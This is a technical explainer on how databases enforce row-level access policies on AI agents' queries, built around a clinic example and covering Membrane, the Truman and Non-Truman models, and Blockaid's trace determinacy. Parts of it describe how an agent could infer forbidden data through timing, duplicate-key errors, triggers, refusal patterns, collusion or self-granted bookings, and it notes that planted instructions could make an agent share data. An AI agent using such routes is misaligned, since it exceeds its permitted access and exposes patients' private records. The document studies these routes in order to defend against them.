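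Even after PostgreSQL rewrites a query, a user can time it or ask the database to display its plan, and either may give clues about how many rows are hidden or which values are common. If that is a concern, according to the PostgreSQL manual, "it is probably unwise to grant any access to the data at all". This is too strict for most companies, since timing normally reveals far less than a printed bill. But an agent can run and time thousands of queries, which makes faint clues more useful to it than to a person.

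Reordering is not enough when users submit whole programs. Apache Spark, which spreads large calculations over many machines, accepts programs in Python and other languages. *Databricks Lakeguard* (2025) notes that such systems often have more limited access controls than SQL databases. In ordinary Spark, the user's program shares memory with the software that adds the filter. As Paduroiu and colleagues explain, the program could remove the filter from the finished plan and run the rest. It could also find the credentials that Spark uses to read the raw data.

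Membrane, which Paduroiu and colleagues built at Amazon, divides the machines into two groups. One group holds the credentials, reads the raw data and applies the filters. The other runs the user's code and receives only rows that have passed the filters. Membrane marks the boundary between the groups in the query plan, and a condition from the user's query can cross it only if the condition is on a fixed list of safe types. The list includes tests of whether a column equals a constant, but excludes conditions that could raise an error, write to a log or run the user's code. When a query joins a safe condition to an unsafe one with AND, Membrane moves only the safe one across.

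Membrane also hides the filter from users, who could otherwise learn the policy from a query plan. In Amazon's tests, most queries without user code took up to 15% longer, and most queries with it took up to 50% longer. That seems a modest slowdown for an agent that writes its own analysis programs. Paduroiu and colleagues call timing attacks difficult or even impossible to prevent, and do not claim to have solved them.

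### Agents that can also write

Many agents also add and change records. PostgreSQL and SQL Server can both filter these writes, so the clinic could stop Rao's agent from changing the records of another doctor's patients. But the agent can still learn something from whether a change succeeds.

Suppose Rao's agent is allowed to register new patients, and the clinic adds an email column that can't contain the same address twice. The agent tries to register someone with Fay's address. If the database reports a duplicate, the agent learns that Fay is already a patient, which the policy doesn't allow it to know. PostgreSQL ignores row policies by design when it checks for duplicates, because otherwise two patients could have the same address.

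Sybase's *Information leakage through predicates* describes a similar problem with links between tables. An employee who handles orders from Iowa wants to know whether a certain New Yorker is a customer, but isn't allowed to read the customer table. The employee changes the name on an Iowa order to the New Yorker's. The database accepts only names from the customer table, so if the change goes through, the New Yorker is a customer. Sybase advises designers not to let such users change the columns that identify rows, and to restrict updates and deletions on linked tables.

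Most earlier research assumed that an attacker could only read data. Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin (2015), in *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control*, tried five attacks by users who can also write data, create views or set triggers, which are procedures that the database runs automatically after a change. They ran the attacks by hand on IBM DB2, Oracle, PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQL Server and Firebird.

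Two of the attacks disclosed data, and both worked on all six systems. One was the duplicate test, and the other exploited a trigger that an administrator had set up for an ordinary purpose. In the clinic, for example, a trigger might check each new newsletter subscriber against a private list of debtors and add those who appear on it to a list for payment reminders. An agent that can edit the newsletter list and read the reminder list could then find out whether Cho is a debtor, without querying the list of debtors, by signing Cho up and checking the reminders for Cho's name.

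The other three attacks gave users more power than the policy intended. In one, a user who could not delete a table's contents set a trigger on a different table. When a colleague with more rights added a row there, the trigger ran with the colleague's rights and deleted the first table's contents. This worked on PostgreSQL, SQL Server and Firebird; the other three systems did not support that kind of trigger. In PostgreSQL, a user who could read a table but had no right to share it could create a view of the table and share that.

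Guarnieri and colleagues tested versions that are now more than ten years old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the current PostgreSQL manual still describes sharing through a view. It says this is not a security hole because anyone who can read the data could copy it into their own table and share that instead, so granting access "means, I trust you". This is a fair answer for an office assistant, the manual's example, but it is less reassuring for an AI agent, because a planted instruction could make the agent share data its user never meant to share.

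Guarnieri and colleagues also designed an access control system that checks every command, including writes and changes to permissions, and prevents all five attacks. They proved it secure against a user who knows the policy, the table structure and every trigger, and who draws conclusions from errors and side effects. They assumed in the proof that users do not work together, but say the method extends to users who do.

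A change in permissions can also leak data if it happens while a query is running. Suppose the clinic moves Ben to another doctor and updates Ben's record in the same transaction. While that transaction is running, Rao's agent asks to read Ben's row and lock it for editing. PostgreSQL may make the agent's query wait for the update and then return the new version of the row. But it checks the policy against the appointments as they stood when the query began, so the agent sees a record it is no longer allowed to read. Extra locks prevent this but slow the database somewhat.

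For most agents, a simpler precaution is an account that cannot create functions, views or triggers and can write only through a few fixed procedures. That would rule out `peek`, the planted trigger and the shared view. The registration procedure would still reveal that Fay is a patient if it reported a duplicate when the agent entered her email address. Giving the same reply for every address and leaving the clinic's staff to sort out duplicates would prevent this, but then the agent could not tell Dr Rao whether the registration went through.

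## Is a filtered answer still a correct answer?

A filtered answer can be wrong even when it discloses nothing the policy forbids. Suppose Dr Rao asks the agent whether Rao's patients have higher bills than the clinic's average. The agent queries the average for Rao's patients and gets 600. It then queries the average for all patients, but the filter removes the other doctors' patients, so it gets 600 again. The agent reports no difference, although the clinic's average is 500. Neither query returns an error, and nothing in the second answer shows that it covers only three of the six patients.

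### Cutting an answer down or refusing it

*Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues, 2004) named two ways for a database to handle a query that exceeds the user's permissions. In the Truman model, the database silently answers from the permitted data alone. The name comes from *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero does not know that his world is artificial. In the Non-Truman model, the database either answers from all its data or refuses. The row filters in PostgreSQL, SQL Server and Oracle follow the Truman model, while Blockaid follows the Non-Truman model.

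*Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model* (Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues) describes a student, Alice, who may see only her own grades. She asks for the highest grade in her databases course. A Truman system returns the highest grade Alice received, so she may conclude that she is the best in the class. A Non-Truman system refuses to answer. Kanza and colleagues see an advantage in refusing, which is that a query means the same thing under any policy, because any answer Alice does receive is true of the whole class. The difficulty is that the system must first establish that the permitted data are enough to answer the query.

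Users can sometimes tell that a Truman answer is incomplete. *Formal Foundations for Access and Inference Control in Databases* (Guarnieri, 2017) gives the example of a company with 1,000 employees and a user who may read the records of 800. If the user requests all the names, a Truman system returns only those 800. If the user can also see the total number of employees, the two answers contradict each other. A Non-Truman system would refuse the request for all the names but would answer a request for the 800 the user may read. Rao's agent could likewise get the figure of 600 from a Non-Truman system, but only by asking for the average for Rao's patients.

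### Sound, secure and maximum

Filtering does less damage to a list than to an average. When the agent asks who is on the East ward, it gets Ana and Ben. Cho is missing, but both names are correct. *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2007) sets out three criteria that capture this difference.

Let D be the contents of a database, P a policy and Q a query. S(D, Q) is the ordinary answer, with no policy in force, and A(D, P, Q) is the answer the system gives under the policy. Two symbols need explaining. R ⊑ T means that every row of R matches a row of T, except that R may have a "withheld" mark in place of some values. D ≡ₚ D′ means that D and D′ contain the same permitted data. The criteria must hold for every database, policy and query:

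```
Sound:    A(D, P, Q) ⊑ S(D, Q)

Secure:   if D ≡ₚ D′, then A(D, P, Q) = A(D′, P, Q)

Maximum:  if R ⊑ S(D′, Q) for every D′ with D ≡ₚ D′,
          then R ⊑ A(D, P, Q)
```

A sound system may leave things out, but whatever it returns is true. A secure system gives the same answer in any two clinics that look the same to the agent. This is a form of noninterference, which means that data outside the policy doesn't affect what an observer sees. A maximum system returns everything that is true in all the clinics that look the same to the agent.

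The average of 600 is secure, because it depends only on Rao's patients, but it is not sound, because the true average is 500. The best answer that is both sound and secure is a single row with the average marked as withheld.

A system can easily meet two of the criteria by giving up the third. A system that always returns nothing is sound and secure, and one that ignores the policy is sound and maximum. Guarnieri adds that a system could be secure and maximum while systematically adding noise to its answers.

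### How masking can add a wrong row

Some filtered lists contain rows that do not belong in them. Wang and colleagues show this with a table of customers in which the policy hides three cells:

| name | age | phone |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | 32 | 111-1111 |
| Mary | 29 | 222-2222 |
| Nick | 34 (hidden) | 333-3333 (hidden) |
| Jack | 21 | 444-4444 |
| Mary | 30 | 555-5555 (hidden) |

A user wants the customers under 25, and asks for them by taking the full list and subtracting everyone aged 25 or over:

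```
SELECT name, phone FROM Customer
MINUS
SELECT name, phone FROM Customer WHERE age >= 25
```

The correct answer is Jack. Suppose the database first replaces each hidden cell with NULL, as in the method of LeFevre and colleagues. The first list still has all five customers. The second list should include Nick because he is 34, but SQL cannot compare NULL with 25, so it leaves him out. He is therefore not removed from the first list, and the answer includes both Jack and Nick.

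Masking shortened the subtracted list, which lengthened the final answer. The same can happen with `NOT IN` and `NOT EXISTS`, SQL's other ways of asking for rows that have no match.

Wang and colleagues fix this by putting only rows that certainly qualify in the first list and every row that might qualify in the subtracted list. Nick might be 25 or over, so he goes on the subtracted list, leaving only Jack in the answer. If the user then asks for customers aged 25 or over, Nick is missing again. The user can work out that Nick's age is hidden but learns nothing about the age itself, because Nick would be missing from both answers at any age.

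The repair slows down queries that subtract but leaves other queries unchanged. In tests on 2007 hardware, a query that subtracts took up to 2 seconds with a table of 10,000 rows. With 100,000 rows, it took 8 seconds in one test and 21 seconds in another, where more rows shared the same values.

Masking with NULL also hides more than necessary. A search for customers `WHERE phone = phone` should return everyone, but with masking it returns only the three whose numbers are visible, because SQL does not treat NULL as equal to itself. Wang and colleagues propose putting a distinct label in each hidden cell, so that the cell equals itself. If two tables refer to people by a hidden social security number, the same label can appear in both, and a query can match names with occupations without revealing the number. Oracle did not support such labels, so their Oracle version used NULL instead and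 sometimes returned less.

### Many queries and several users

An agent can send thousands of queries and compare the answers, and several agents can pool what they have learned. Wang and colleagues proved that a system needs no stronger guarantee against this than against a single query.

Suppose users send queries Q₁ to Qₙ under policies P₁ to Pₙ, and that D and D′ contain the same permitted data under every one of these policies. Somebody collects all the answers and runs a computation f on them. If the system is secure for single queries, then for any f:

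```
f(A(D, P₁, Q₁), …, A(D, Pₙ, Qₙ)) = f(A(D′, P₁, Q₁), …, A(D′, Pₙ, Qₙ))
```

The proof uses security for one query, which means that each answer A(D, Pᵢ, Qᵢ) equals A(D′, Pᵢ, Qᵢ). The computation f gets the same inputs from both databases, so it gives the same result. This still holds when each query depends on earlier answers, because those answers are the same for both databases and lead to the same next query.

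At the clinic, Rao's agent therefore cannot tell whether Cho owes 400 or 4,000, no matter what series of questions it asks. If it halves the range ten times, it gets the same ten answers whichever amount Cho owes.

The policy determines which databases the theorem treats as equivalent. Suppose the clinic's accounts agent may see only the total of the East ward's bills, and Cho is the only patient on the ward whose bill Rao's agent can't read. If the two agents know this and pool their data, they can work out Cho's bill by subtraction, which neither could do alone. This does not contradict the theorem, because databases with different ward totals are not equivalent under the accounts agent's policy. The theorem guarantees that colluding users learn no more than their permitted data reveal when combined, which may still be more than the clinic intended.

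The theorem also assumes that the data do not change between queries, so it does not cover the agent that finds out whether Fay is a patient by trying to register her email address. Wang and colleagues left open the case of a user who queries, updates the database and queries again. Guarnieri and colleagues point out that the security definitions proposed for both the Truman and the Non-Truman model also assume unchanging data. The formulas also assume that a user sees only the answer, so a system that meets them could still leak information through its error messages or response times.

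### No system can always give the best answer

Wang and colleagues proved that their method is sound and secure, but did not claim that it is maximum. They illustrate the difficulty with a condition that is true whatever a customer's age, such as `age > 30 OR age <= 30`. (They print 29 as the second number, which misses anyone aged exactly 30.) Nick's age is hidden, but he satisfies the condition at any age, so a maximum system must recognise that the condition is always true and include him. When conditions can multiply whole numbers and test whether the results are equal, recognising this can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case.

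Guarnieri and Basin call an algorithm optimal if it meets all three criteria. In *Optimal Security-Aware Query Processing* (2014), they proved that no optimal algorithm exists for the relational calculus, a logical language for database queries. SQL can express everything the relational calculus can, so the result also applies to SQL.

Guarnieri's thesis gives a short proof, using yes-or-no queries, that no optimal algorithm exists for the full relational calculus. The proof uses a policy that permits nothing, so all databases look the same to the user. Under this policy, an optimal algorithm must answer yes if the query is true on every database, answer no if it is false on every database, and otherwise withhold the answer. It therefore answers no exactly when the query is never true, so it could determine whether any given query is true on some database. But logicians already knew that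 this problem is undecidable for the full relational calculus.

A Non-Truman system has the same limitation, because no algorithm can accept exactly those queries that the permitted data can answer. The two models differ when the answer is a list, since a system can return part of a list. Yes-or-no queries have no partial answers, so an optimal Truman algorithm for them also works as an optimal Non-Truman one.

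Optimal algorithms exist for some simpler queries. One such class is the existential fragment, whose queries ask whether any rows meet some condition and make no claims about all rows. It covers many everyday queries that select rows, match them between tables and return some columns, but the policy must be written in the same restricted language. Even for simple yes-or-no queries under row-level policies, the problem is coNP-complete in the size of the data, so no known method stays fast on every large database. Guarnieri suggests using an optimal algorithm where a fast one exists and a weaker one elsewhere.

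A system for full SQL has to give up one of the criteria, and the maximum criterion is usually the one to give up. An agent can ask for data that a sound and secure system left out, but it may be unable to tell that an unsound answer is false.

### Refusals and marked answers for agents

A silently filtered answer is risky for an agent because the agent may act on it. Suppose the clinic lets Rao's agent see every patient's name, but only Rao's appointments. A colleague asks the agent to write to any patient who has no appointment, and it runs this query:

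```
SELECT name FROM Patients
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT patient FROM Appointments)
```

The filter hides the other doctors' appointments, so the answer is Cho, Eli and Fay. The agent writes to all three, although each of them has an appointment with another doctor. A receptionist who knew that the screen showed only Rao's appointments might have checked first.

A refusal would have prevented the letters, but it would also have stopped the task. The agent could sometimes continue by asking a narrower question, such as which patients have no appointment with Rao. This is easier if the refusal explains which data the agent may use. An assistant like Ocean avoids some refusals by taking "all" to mean all the rows the user may see, but it needs to tell the user it has done this, or the user may mistake a partial list for a complete one.

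A refusal can disclose something if it depends on hidden data. For example, a checker might run each query and refuse only if the answer contains another doctor's patient. Rao's agent requests everyone over 57 and gets a refusal. It then requests everyone over 58 and gets Dia. Together, the two responses reveal that another doctor has a patient aged exactly 58, which is Fay's age. Databases that release only statistics can leak through refusals in a similar way.

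Guarnieri's rule for the Non-Truman model avoids this. The system answers if the result would be the same in every database with the same permitted data, and refuses otherwise. It therefore makes the same decision for any two clinics that look the same to the agent, so the agent learns nothing about the hidden data from a refusal. Under this rule, the system would refuse both of the agent's questions about age.

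A middle way is to return part of the answer and label it as partial. *Partial results in database systems*, by Lang, Nehme and colleagues, studies this for queries that continue after a data source fails, since some users prefer part of an answer to none. Its framework lets the system analyse what a partial result means. Similar labels could tell an agent whether a filtered list is only missing rows or may contain wrong ones.

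A query can have more than one best partial answer. Suppose a policy leaves a user unable to tell whether Ana owes 200 and Ben 900, or the other way round. The system could truthfully return the two names with the amounts withheld, or the two amounts with the names withheld. No two-row table can show both the names and the amounts without pairing them, so Guarnieri's optimal algorithm returns both versions.

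When a data source fails, reporting how much is missing is usually harmless, but under an access policy that amount may be secret. Rao's original policy does not let the agent learn who else is a patient. If a search for Fay returned "one row withheld" and a search for Gus returned "no rows", the agent would know that Fay is a patient and Gus is not. The mark therefore has to meet the secure criterion along with the rest of the answer. One way to do this is to attach "covers Dr Rao's patients only" to every answer from the Patients table, whether or not the filter removed anything.

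That label also makes the 600 a correct answer to a narrower question. An agent that read the label could tell Rao it had no figure for the whole clinic, instead of reporting that there was no difference.

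## When can a query be answered from permitted data alone?

A query can be answered from permitted data alone if no change to the hidden data could affect its answer. A Non-Truman system has to test for this because it either returns the complete answer or refuses. Researchers have defined the test in several ways, which differ mainly in what information the checker has about the database. For example, one version lets Dr Rao's agent see Ben's bill immediately, while another requires the agent to look up Rao's appointments first.

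### Authorization views

Rizvi and colleagues proposed writing the policy as a set of authorization views, which define what a user may learn. The agent queries the ordinary tables, and the system runs a query unchanged if the views hold enough information to answer it. The clinic's policy already has this form. Its first view, here called MyAppointments, holds Rao's appointments, and its second, MyPatients, holds the full rows of Rao's patients.

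An administrator can put a placeholder for the user's identity in a view, so that one definition works for every doctor. Byun explains that if users had to query the views by name, programmers would need different code for users with different views. Querying the tables directly also helps agents, since they need only one description of the tables to write queries for any doctor.

Views can also express permissions that row and cell filters cannot. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a calendar that lets people see when their coworkers are busy, but not which meetings they attend. A view can combine the event and attendance tables and return only names and times. A cell filter would have to reveal the event numbers that link the two tables, and these show who is meeting whom.

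### Valid on every database, or only on this one

Suppose Rao's agent asks for the bills of Rao's patients on the East ward:

```
SELECT p.name, p.bill
FROM Patients p JOIN Appointments a ON a.patient = p.id
WHERE a.doctor = 'Rao' AND p.ward = 'East'
```

JOIN matches each patient with that patient's appointments. The same question can be written using only the views:

```
SELECT p.name, p.bill
FROM MyPatients p JOIN MyAppointments a ON a.patient = p.id
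WHERE p.ward = 'East'
```

Rizvi and colleagues call a query unconditionally valid if another query, written using only the permitted data, returns the same rows on every possible database. The system still runs the original query. The second query is used only to show that the permitted data are enough to answer it.

Ben's bill is harder:

```
SELECT bill FROM Patients WHERE id = 2
```

The obvious candidate for an equivalent query replaces Patients with MyPatients. Both versions return 900 today, but if Ben were another doctor's patient, the original would still return the bill and the candidate would return nothing. The query is therefore conditionally valid but not unconditionally valid. Conditionally valid means that the two versions agree on every database where the views have their current contents, which they do here because Ben is one of Rao's patients in all of those databases.

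Zhang and Mendelzon illustrate conditional validity with a company where employees may see progress reports for the projects they work on. Employee 88 asks who has reported progress on both XP1 and XP2. If the view contains reports on both projects, 88 must work on both, and the system can answer. If it contains reports on XP2 only, the system refuses. The system also refuses if the view is empty, because that could mean either that 88 is not on the projects or that nobody has reported on them. But if another view shows that 88 works on both projects, the empty view means there are no reports, and the system can safely return an empty answer.

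Zhang and Mendelzon test a query by adding to it the facts that the views' contents imply, then looking for an ordinary rewriting. The search always ends for queries that only select rows and match them between tables, because a query that uses n tables needs at most n uses of a view. But the work can grow exponentially with the size of the query and of the views' contents, which is a problem if a view holds thousands of rows. Rizvi and colleagues instead added inference rules to an existing query optimizer. Zhang and Mendelzon call those rules incomplete, so a checker that relied on them would refuse some valid queries.

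### Determinacy

Both kinds of validity depend on the existence of a second query written with the views. Determinacy requires only that the views fix the answer:

```
The views V₁, …, Vₖ determine the query Q if,
for every pair of databases D₁ and D₂:

    if Vᵢ(D₁) = Vᵢ(D₂) for every view Vᵢ, then Q(D₁) = Q(D₂)
```

If a query has an equivalent written with the views alone, the views determine it, because that equivalent has the same inputs on any two databases whose views match. Whether the converse holds depends on the language available for the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues mention a case where simple views determine a simple query, but no monotone rewriting exists. (A query is monotone if adding rows to the database can never remove rows from its answer.) Theorists are still working out when a query that the views determine can also be rewritten using them. *Interpolation and Query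 Rewriting* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no queries in one restricted logical language, the accessible data determine a query exactly when there is a plan for answering it from those data.

Determinacy is undecidable even for simple views and queries, so a practical checker has to refuse some queries that it could safely allow.

### Ben's bill before and after reading the appointments

Plain determinacy never allows the query for Ben's bill, because there are possible clinics where Rao does not treat Ben and the views do not fix the bill. Web applications send queries like this all the time. They look up whether a user has access to something and then fetch it by its number. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed Blockaid to take account of the trace, the record of earlier queries and their answers. They call the resulting test trace determinacy:

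```
A query Q passes, given earlier queries Q₁, …, Qₙ with answers O₁, …, Oₙ,
if Q(D₁) = Q(D₂) for every pair of databases D₁ and D₂ where:

    V(D₁) = V(D₂)             for every view V in the policy
    Qᵢ(D₁) = Oᵢ = Qᵢ(D₂)      for every earlier query Qᵢ
```

The second condition removes any pair of databases that contradicts what the agent has already seen. Suppose the agent asks for Ben's bill before anything else. The trace is empty, so the pairs include one where another doctor treats Ben and his bill differs between the two databases, and Blockaid refuses the query. The agent then reads Rao's appointments, which the policy always allows, and finds patients 1, 2 and 4. In every remaining pair, Ben is Rao's patient in both databases, so MyPatients contains his row in both. The rows must match, so Blockaid now allows the query for Ben's bill.

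The table compares the three tests on the clinic's data.

| Test | What the checker knows about the data | Ben's bill, asked first | Ben's bill, after reading the appointments | Cho's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional validity | nothing | refused | refused | refused |
| Conditional validity | current contents of the views | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Trace determinacy | answers the agent has received | refused | allowed | refused |

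Under trace determinacy, a longer trace can only add to what the agent may ask, because each answer leaves fewer pairs of databases to consider. This reveals nothing beyond the views, since they already determined every answer the agent received.

The wording of a request still matters when it changes the question. Suppose the agent has read the appointments and asks for the bill `WHERE name = 'Ben'`. Blockaid refuses, because another doctor might also have a patient called Ben, whose bill would appear in the answer. The agent can ask for patient 2 instead, or limit the search to Rao's patients. Blockaid considers only databases that obey the real one's constraints, so if the clinic's database required names to be unique, the search by name would pass once the agent had read Ben's row.

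### How Blockaid checks a query

Blockaid translates the test into a formula for SMT solvers, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare rules. The formula describes a counterexample, a pair of databases that would make the query unsafe. For Ben's bill, after the agent has read the appointments, it amounts to this:

```
MyAppointments is the same in D₁ and D₂
MyPatients is the same in D₁ and D₂
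Rao has an appointment with patient 2 in both D₁ and D₂
The bill of patient 2 differs between D₁ and D₂
```

These statements cannot all be true. The third puts patient 2 in MyPatients in both databases, and the second then makes the bills equal, which contradicts the fourth. When a solver proves such a contradiction, Blockaid allows the query. Without the third statement, a solver can find two databases that satisfy the rest, and Blockaid blocks the query. Blockaid runs several solvers in parallel, stops when one finishes, and blocks the query if none finishes within five seconds.

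Some parts of SQL have no direct translation into this kind of logic. Blockaid replaces a query that uses them with one that reveals at least as much. For example, it treats a sum of bills as a request for each bill, and a column used for sorting as part of the output. The sorting rule would stop the front desk's agent from ranking patients by what they owe, although the 2022 prototype did not yet apply it. Blockaid does not support GROUP BY, EXISTS or several other features.

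These replacements are safe but cause unnecessary refusals. They also do not work for views, because a view that released a ward's total would become permission to see every bill on the ward. The 2022 design therefore seems unable to support the version of the clinic's policy that lets Rao's agent see ward totals.

Blockaid also doesn't always give equivalent requests the same verdict. To save time, it gives its solvers very little arithmetic. They can infer that a is less than c if a is less than b and b is less than c, but not that 2 is the only whole number between 1 and 3. Blockaid would therefore allow `id = 2` but refuse `id > 1 AND id < 3`, even after the agent had read the appointments. Such a refusal reveals no forbidden data, but an agent that varies its SQL might get refusals it could not explain.

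Another shortcut is to check a stricter condition, which solvers handle faster. It requires that if every row in the first database's views also appears in the second's, every row in the query's answer on the first also appears in its answer on the second. Any query that passes this test also passes trace determinacy, but some queries about missing data fail it. For example, the policy's views determine which of Rao's patients have no follow-up booked with Rao, but a query for those patients would fail the stricter test because an extra booking removes a patient from the list.

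### Why a looser checker would leak

Zhang and colleagues proved that a checker is safe if it allows only queries that pass trace determinacy, and that a checker like Blockaid cannot safely allow any others. They define safety as noninterference, which requires an application's output for a given user and request to be the same on any two databases with the same permitted data.

The proof of the first half resembles Wang and colleagues' argument about a series of queries. If the same program runs on two such clinics, every query the checker allows gets the same answer in both, so the traces, the checker's later decisions and the final output also match.

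For the second half, suppose a checker allows a query that fails the test. Then there are two clinics with the same permitted data and the same trace, but different answers to the query. Someone could write a program that repeats the queries in the trace, ignores the answers, then sends this query and prints the result. The output would differ between the two clinics, which would reveal hidden data.

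This second half applies only to checkers that decide from the query and the trace. If a checker could run its own queries on the permitted data, it could look up whether Rao treats Ben and safely allow the first request for the bill. Zhang and colleagues decided against this, partly because it is hard to choose the right lookups and slow to fetch all the permitted data. They also argued that an ordinary web application should not send such a query, because without Blockaid the query would leak data whenever the user lacked access.

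The theorem does not cover side channels such as the time a query takes. But Blockaid's refusals, like those under Guarnieri's rule, give the agent no information about hidden data.

### Reusing decisions

A solver often takes hundreds of milliseconds to check one query, and a web page may require dozens. Blockaid therefore stores each approval as a decision template that covers similar queries. For Ben's bill, the template would let the doctor's agent read patient y's bill if the trace contains an appointment between the current doctor and patient y. Blockaid could then reuse the template for any doctor and patient without calling the solvers again.

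To make a template, Blockaid starts with the approved query and its trace. It removes trace entries one at a time and puts one back if the query fails without it. It then replaces specific values such as Rao and 2 with variables, and searches for a small set of conditions on those variables under which the query is still safe. Here, the doctor in the appointment must be the current user, and the patient must be the one in the query. Finally, a solver checks that the template is safe in every case it covers.

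Some templates were narrower than necessary. One from an online shop applied only to orders with exactly three product variants. Templates can also expose mistakes in a policy. While writing views for a course management system, Zhang and colleagues left a condition out of one, and Blockaid produced a template that let an instructor on one course see the assignments for every course.

### Tests on three web applications

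Zhang and colleagues tested Blockaid on three applications. For diaspora\*, a social network, they wrote a policy of 108 views and changed 19 lines of the application's code. For Spree, software for online shops, they wrote 84 views and changed 64 lines, and for Autolab, a course management system, they wrote 57 views and changed 96 lines. Many of the changes stopped an application from fetching data before checking whether the user could see it.

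They then measured five pages from each application. With every decision already cached, Blockaid added 2% to 12% to the median page load time. The table gives median times for five of the fifteen pages, starting with the modified application without Blockaid.

| Page | Without Blockaid | Blockaid, decisions cached | Blockaid, no cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| diaspora\*: a simple post | 169 ms | 174 ms | 2.5 s |
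| Spree: shopping cart | 118 ms | 124 ms | 7.6 s |
| Spree: a past order | 164 ms | 173 ms | 39 s |
| Autolab: an assignment | 103 ms | 115 ms | 3.5 s |
| Autolab: grades for 51 students | 474 ms | 504 ms | 72 s |

So the low overhead depends almost entirely on the cache, which the researchers filled by loading each page 3,000 times before measuring. Blockaid did not wrongly refuse any query, but the test covered only fifteen pages, and the researchers had already rewritten some queries to avoid unsupported SQL.

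Writing the policy for Spree took one researcher about a month, mostly spent working out what the application was supposed to allow. During this work, the researchers also found two errors in Autolab's own access checks. *Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications* (2024) compared handwritten views with policies extracted from applications and found that the views can be wrong too.

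### Queries from an exploring agent

The theorem is promising for agents because it covers every program, including an agent that obeys a planted instruction. If such an agent got its information about the clinic only through Blockaid, its replies to Rao still could not depend on other doctors' patients. This holds even if the language model makes random choices, as long as those choices do not depend on hidden data.

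The practical results carry over less well to agents. A web developer can fix a query once, after Blockaid rejects it in testing, but an agent writes new queries for each task. The agents that Liu and colleagues recorded often began by looking at sample rows, distinct values or totals. At the clinic, a request for any five rows from the Patients table would fail because they might include other doctors' patients, so the agent would have to limit even its first query to Rao's patients.

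It could do this more easily if its prompt described the views. Liu and colleagues found that hints about the data, such as which column held the relevant information, cut the average number of queries per run by 18%. Those hints were meant to help the agent find data, but a description of its permissions might similarly prevent some refused queries.

Refusals are also slow. Blockaid does not cache them, because Zhang and colleagues expected them to be rare in a working application. The solvers are better at proving that no counterexample exists than at finding one, so a forbidden query may take up the full five seconds. An agent that keeps trying variations of a forbidden query would face that delay each time.

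It is less clear how much caching would help with approved queries. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make 50 separate attempts at each question in the BIRD benchmark. When they broke the queries into steps, the distinct steps were often less than 10–20% of the total. That repetition may not carry over to caching, because all 50 attempts were at the same question, and a decision template has to match a whole query and the relevant part of its trace. However, agents can tolerate slower checks than web pages can. A few hundred milliseconds per query would add several seconds to a run of a dozen queries, and the language model may well take longer than that to write them.

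The limits on SQL are probably a bigger obstacle, since agents that analyse data rely on grouping and totals. Wu measured a similar problem with FactGate, which accepts a different subset of SQL that includes grouping but not OR, subqueries or division. FactGate accepted 55% of 40 statements that Wu had set aside for testing, all written by language models.

### Memory, changing data and writes

Blockaid clears the trace at the end of each web request, but an agent may keep what it read for much longer. Suppose Rao's agent read the appointments yesterday and requests Ben's bill today. Because the trace is empty, Blockaid blocks the query and the agent has to read the appointments again, which is inconvenient but harmless.

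Keeping the trace longer would be more dangerous. If Ben moved to another doctor overnight, yesterday's trace would still list Ben as Rao's patient, and Blockaid would allow a query that the policy now forbids. Blockaid's guarantee assumes that the answers in the trace stay true until the request ends.

One solution is to stop the data from changing during a task. FactGate ties each task to a fixed copy of the database, and its record of released facts covers the agent's retries and any subtasks it delegates. A trace could also last for a whole task this way, but the agent would work with old data and permissions. Alternatively, the checker could look up the current appointments itself, as Zhang and colleagues considered. They objected that an application should not need such help, but this objection is weaker for an agent, which has no access checks written in advance. Choosing the lookups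 would still be difficult.

Shared memory is harder to handle. Liu and colleagues propose a store where agents save what they learn about a database for later tasks. If Rao's agent saved Ben's bill there, another doctor's agent could read it without querying the database. Blockaid partly solves this problem for web caches. A programmer labels each kind of cached item with the queries that could produce it, and Blockaid checks those queries whenever the application reads the item. An agent's notes would need similar labels, which would be hard to write if one sentence combined several answers.

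Blockaid checks only reads, and an agent that can also write may be able to change its own permissions. Suppose Rao's agent can book appointments. It books Cho with Dr Rao, reads Rao's appointments, and then asks for Cho's bill. Blockaid allows the request because Cho is now Rao's patient. This is correct under the policy, but the policy lets the agent add to the table that determines what it may read. The clinic could prevent this by having staff confirm new patients before they count as Rao's.

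Blockaid assumes that the user will see everything the application fetches. This is a sensible precaution for an agent, since anything a language model reads may appear in its reply. But it rules out Oracle's example of a sales agent that works with pricing rules its user is not allowed to see.

### View-based systems for agents in 2026

No system published by late 2026 seems to apply trace determinacy to an AI agent's queries, though several cover part of the problem. *PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) uses views to control answers to questions in ordinary language. A hospital might let a researcher on an approved HIV study see certain records and deny them to a budget analyst. A language model translates such rules into SQL views that people can inspect before anyone asks a question. Models reached F1 scores of up to 0.89 on this translation. PIMENTO leaked nothing in tests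 where the views were correct, but a mistranslated rule could still release the wrong records.

PIMENTO's views select the records that it may release without added noise. In one mode, it can also count the remaining records and release that count with random noise added. This is closer to a filter than to Blockaid's test of whether the views determine a query's answer.

FactGate does keep a history, and counts each new fact towards a limit. Earlier answers therefore reduce the number of new facts the agent can still get, whereas in Blockaid they can only make more queries permissible. FactGate took between 21.8 and 144 times as long as a direct query in Wu's tests. *Data Flow Control*, by Summers and a different Wu, adds almost no delay, but it checks one query at a time and leaves policies on sequences of an agent's actions to future work.

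## Why can no checker decide every case?

No checker can decide every case because a database query can describe the run of any computer program. A checker that was right about every query would therefore have to predict what every program will do, and no algorithm can do that. This limit applies to anything that runs on a computer, including a language model, and faster hardware does not change it. But a checker can still be right every time it approves a query, and it can decide every case for some restricted kinds of query.

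### What undecidable means

The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in slightly different terms, that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case.

The proof starts by supposing that somebody has written a program called `halts`, which takes the text of any program and an input, and always reports correctly whether that program stops on that input. Somebody else could then write this:

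```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) reports "stops":  loop for ever
    otherwise:                       stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops for ever if `halts` reports that it will stop, and stops if `halts` reports that it will run for ever. The report is wrong either way, so `halts` cannot exist.

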